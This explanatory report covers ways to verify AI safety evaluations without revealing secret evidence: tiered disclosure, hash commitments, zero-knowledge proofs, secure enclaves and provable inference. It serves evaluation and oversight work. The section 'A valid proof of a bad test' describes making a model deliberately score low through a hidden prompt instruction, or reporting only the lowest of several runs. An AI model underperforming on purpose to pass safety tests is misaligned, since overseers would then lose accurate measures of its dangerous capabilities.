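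Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope, the evidence needed to check it, and any uncertainty caused by limits on access. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and data, enough to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
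| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a review panel or approved auditors, and a public summary with reasons for the redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | A statement of the claim and why nobody can review the evidence | Background only |

Authors could still mention a claim in the restricted tier, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release. The panel could also move evidence into the public tier if it didn't think the secrecy was necessary. Redaction would then have a downside for authors, which it mostly doesn't under voluntary reporting. A company that hides a weak test for convenience would have to show it to the panel or give up its conclusion.

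Critics would likely object that the rule would restrict papers on the most dangerous subjects the most. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that some evidence may be too sensitive even for confidential review, such as tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer with excellent but secret evidence that its model can't help with such weapons then couldn't claim this in a NeurIPS paper. That seems acceptable for a scientific conference, because readers couldn't tell this developer from one with poor evidence. It would be a worse rule for governments, which may have to act on secret evidence and can employ people with security clearance to read it.

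The proposal would also apply only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, while companies make most of their safety claims in model reports and risk reports. Companies could adopt the same principle there without waiting for a conference to require it. If nobody outside the company has seen the evidence, a developer could write "our staff found no sign of this capability in the tests we ran" instead of "the model does not have this capability". If an outside reviewer has seen it, the developer could name the reviewer and state how much the reviewer could check.

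METR's finding on pace would fall between the tiers. METR is an outside party that saw Anthropic's evidence, but it also made the claim, and no separate panel has checked its reading of the redacted parts. By the proposal's logic, it is well supported that most people on one independent team judged the pace to have roughly doubled, but a second group would need to see the same evidence before the doubling itself was well supported.

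## Cryptographic proofs about hidden evidence

When a reviewer vouches for hidden evidence, readers have to trust the reviewer. Cryptography can remove most of the need for that trust for a few narrow claims. A developer can prove that a withheld report hasn't changed since a given date, or that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the report or the model.

### How a commitment works

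A commitment is a published code that ties its publisher to one version of a hidden document. The code is made with a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files that produce the same string.

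Suppose a developer wants to fix a model's score on a secret test in March and reveal it in September.

1. It writes the score, 41 out of 100, in a file m.
2. It draws a long random number r and keeps both r and m secret.
3. It calculates c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means writing one after the other.
4. It publishes c in March.
5. In September it publishes r and m, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the result is c.

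The random number is necessary because the score has only 101 possible values. If the developer had published H(m), a reader could hash every number from 0 to 100 in well under a second and find the match. A 256-bit random number would force the reader to try up to 2^256 random numbers for each score, which no computer could do. A long report is harder to guess than a score, but someone who knew everything in it except one figure could still try each possible value, so the random number is always worth adding.

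It should also have a fixed length. Otherwise, a developer whose combined string ended in 734 could later claim a score of either 34 or 4.

If the developer publishes c somewhere it can't backdate, the commitment proves that the document existed by then and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the document is true or complete, or that the test was well designed. South, the invented developer with a twelve-question test, could commit to its result as easily as a developer with an excellent test.

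Developers can also cheat by making too many commitments. A developer could publish 101 commitments, one for each possible score, then later open whichever it liked and not mention the rest. To prevent this, developers could number their commitments, state what each is for, and eventually account for all of them.

A simple use would be to publish the hash of the unredacted version next to every redacted report. With the hash, California's attorney general could check that nobody had edited the unredacted copy that state law requires developers to keep. Two reviewers could also confirm that they had read the same document.

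A developer can commit to each question in a test separately, then let an outsider pick some at random to inspect. If 40 of 200 questions had nothing to do with the threat, a random ten would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The other 190 questions would stay secret.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, more than 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so the company published cryptographic commitments to some of them and promised to release the details once the flaws were patched.

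Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of these hashes on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, with 7,349 entries as of November 2. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after reporting the flaw, then the software's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, so the company can't quietly remove its mistakes.

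The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the day the company calculated or first listed the hash. A sceptical reader can rely only on the earliest date someone else saved a copy of the page.

A hash also can't show whether a finding is a real flaw or a false alarm. The evidence that most of the flaws are real comes from outside security firms, which had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94%. Anthropic also reported some findings directly to maintainers without this check. Similarly, if Anthropic and OpenAI published hashes of the cryptographic weaknesses they restricted in December, the hashes wouldn't show the public how serious the weaknesses were.

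### Google's hidden quantum circuit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without revealing which is red. The friend puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would get 20 rounds in a row right about once in a million attempts. Modern versions prove statements about computer programs and need no back and forth.

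Google used a cryptographic proof in March 2026 to support a result about code-breaking. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies in a few minutes, using about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. They withheld the circuits, which are the exact sequences of quantum operations. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, explain that they didn't want to help attackers, but that an alarming estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in the currencies.

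Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the proof worked. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 random inputs, and stops if any answer is wrong. The program also counts the circuit's operations and its qubits, the units of a quantum computer's memory. Google then proved that it had a circuit that passed every test and stayed within stated limits on operations and qubits.

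A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 tries. One that failed on one input in 10,000 would pass about 40% of the time, but the attack can tolerate rare failures. The proof covered only one critical step of the attack. The estimate of a few minutes also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which readers have to judge as they would in any other paper.

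Trail of Bits, a security company, then forged a proof by exploiting mistakes in Google's program that made it undercount the resources a circuit uses. The company had made no advance in quantum computing, but its forged proof passed Google's own verification with better figures than Google's on every measure. The circuit supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the program, and the mistakes did not affect Google's scientific claims.

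The error was in Google's program, not in the mathematics. The forged proof correctly showed that the program had accepted a circuit, but the program should have rejected it. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. It found the mistakes only because Google had published the program and instructions for making proofs. An evaluator who hides a test's questions should likewise publish the code that scores the answers, if that can be done safely.

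Google's secret lasted about two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), by one of the Google paper's authors, recounts how the French researcher André Schrottenloher combined ideas from the Google team's earlier papers and published circuits with similar resource requirements. Gidney had expected something like this, because announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney now thinks "we should just publish openly."

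Two months of secrecy is not much, but the proof also let outsiders check an estimate that defenders needed for planning. Gidney's objections apply to AI evaluation when a developer proves that a model can do something dangerous, because the announcement would still attract attackers. They matter much less when the result is a low score, because there is no hidden method for attackers to look for.

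### Benchmarks with hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a benchmark that developers can score without seeing the correct answers. The evaluator publishes the questions with a hash of each answer. A developer runs the questions through its model, hashes the replies, and counts how many match.

This takes almost no computation, but it gives much weaker protection than an ordinary commitment. To check replies, developers need any random number that went into the hashes, so attackers can get it too. An attacker can then hash one guess after another until something matches, which leaves multiple-choice questions with no protection. The evaluator can slow the guessing by choosing a hash function that takes, say, a second to calculate. Trying a million possible answers would then take about 12 days on one computer, but only 17 minutes on a thousand.

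The hashes can help an attacker who has already narrowed down the answer. If a model suggests 20 answers and the attacker can't tell which one is right, they can find it by hashing each one and comparing the result with the published hash. *Hashmarks* acknowledges an "imperfect balance" between testing dangerous knowledge and preventing people from acquiring it.

Replies also have to match exactly, so "flour" doesn't count if the evaluator hashed "plain flour". The method therefore suits questions with short, standard answers that are hard to guess. It can't grade a long plan, and it leaves the questions public, which may itself reveal hazardous details.

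### Tests inside secure hardware

A developer may not want to give an evaluator its model's weights, and the evaluator may not want the developer to see the test. Secure hardware lets them run the test anyway. Some chips have an isolated area, called an enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. The chip also signs a hash of the program it has loaded, so people can check remotely which program is running.

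Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this kind of computing, describes how an audit would work. The evaluator supplies the questions and the code to run them, and the developer supplies the model weights. Both inspect and approve the code. The test then runs inside the enclave, and only the results they agreed on leave it.

Agreeing on the output matters because a dishonest evaluator could write code that hides pieces of the weights in a long results file. If the enclave releases only the number of correct answers out of 200, each run can reveal less than eight bits of information about the weights. A dishonest developer could also try to smuggle out the questions, so the evaluator has to inspect the developer's code just as carefully.

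Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* in 2025 and used it to run typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Tests in secure hardware usually cost only a little more than ordinary ones, because the chip does the same calculations in both cases. This makes the method practical for large models and long tests.

In exchange, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its signing keys. Nvidia doesn't claim that the protections on its H100, a widely used AI chip, cover sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious gap if the developer keeps the chip in its own building and has a reason to cheat. Running the audit in a data centre that neither side controls would help.

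### Proving which model answered

Zero-knowledge proofs can do part of this job without secure chips. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with outside cryptographers. A model's provider publishes a commitment to the weights, and each reply comes with a proof that those weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

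Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, and an ordinary processor checks each proof in about 17 seconds. Proving a reply takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it. That is a lot of computation for everyday use, but FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, while the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

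At these speeds, an evaluator could feasibly prove a model's replies to a whole benchmark. If a test had 200 questions and each reply ran to the full 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove them all in about half an hour. The proofs would take up nearly four gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take just under an hour.

FlashProve can't yet cover longer tests because it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), or roughly 750 words including the question. The sample answer in STREAM, with its long redacted procedures, wouldn't fit, and neither would a red-teaming session or a long cyberattack exercise. In an uplift trial, the proof could cover the model's replies but not what the volunteers did with them.

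FlashProve also depends on software that may contain mistakes. The team wrote FlashProve's main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all match, so people still have to compare them. Google's experience suggests this comparison deserves a lot of effort.

Cryptographic proofs are probably most useful to evaluation for showing that the model people use is the one that was tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on verifying AI thought it was already feasible to prove which version of a model is running. A customer could then tell whether an outside evaluator's results still applied or the developer had since changed the model. The proof wouldn't cover filters that screen requests before they reach the model, so a developer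 could weaken those without anyone noticing.

FlashProve hides a model's weights, but anyone checking a reply sees both the question and the reply. To prove a score on a secret test, a developer would also have to commit to the questions and answer key, then prove that the model's hidden replies earned the published score. Researchers have made proofs of this kind for smaller models. They work best when a simple program can mark the answers, because a mathematical proof cannot include a human grader's judgment.

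| Method | Cost | Demonstrated scale | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Almost nothing | Thousands of software flaws | The hash function and an outside record of the date |
| Hashed answers | Almost nothing | A proposal | That attackers can't guess the answers |
| Secure hardware | Usually a little more than an ordinary test | Benchmarks on Llama 3.1 | The chip's maker, the agreed code, and whoever can reach the machine |
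| Google's proof | Far more computing than running the same program normally | A circuit with up to 17 million operations | The checking program and the proof software |
| FlashProve | 70 to 95 times the usual chip time | A 400-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens at a time | The verification software |

### A valid proof of a bad test

Suppose a developer proves that its model scored 25% on a secret test. The proof could be valid even if the test had only twelve questions or covered an irrelevant subject. Even with good questions, the developer could have hidden an instruction in the prompt telling the model to answer badly. The proof would still be valid, because the model did produce those answers.

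A developer could also run the test ten different ways and prove only the lowest score. Committing to the exact prompts and number of attempts before testing would make this harder, but someone would still have to decide whether the prompts were good enough to bring out the model's ability.

Google's proof avoided most of these problems because it showed that something was possible. Everyone agreed on what the circuit had to calculate, and one working circuit was enough. Proving that a model can do a well-defined task is similar. But developers more often want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, and a proof that it failed 200 times doesn't show how hard they tried to make it succeed. Cryptography therefore helps least with claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which need the most detailed evidence.

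### Inspecting warheads without seeing them

Arms control inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. To verify that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads, they want to measure the radiation from each one, but a detailed measurement could reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria inside sealed electronics, and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

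Before anyone can build the device, both sides have to agree on what it will measure. They might decide, for example, that a warhead must contain more than a certain mass of plutonium of a certain quality. A green light then shows only that the object meets those criteria. It could be a plain lump of the right plutonium instead of a warhead. The negotiators can discuss this weakness beforehand because the criteria, unlike the measurements, aren't secret.

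The host country fears that the device will leak the country's secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show a green light. One precaution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to verify nuclear warheads based on zero-knowledge proofs. Inspectors would compare each warhead with one they already believed to be genuine, using detectors preloaded so that a match produced a uniform reading that revealed nothing about the design. They would still need a reason to believe that the reference warhead was genuine. They might choose it at random from a deployed missile, where a country would be unlikely to keep a fake.

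A secret AI test needs to be checked before anyone can rely on proofs about it. A developer and a government institute could agree on the threat model, the pass mark and the amount of elicitation, and specialists from outside the company could read the questions and decide whether they measure the danger. The specialists would then publish a cryptographic commitment to the approved test. Secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof could later show that each new model was tested on the same questions, without the specialists having to be present.

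The agreement would expire much sooner than one about warheads because AI models change, unlike plutonium. Once most new models pass the test, or users find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, the specialists would have to read and approve a new set of questions.
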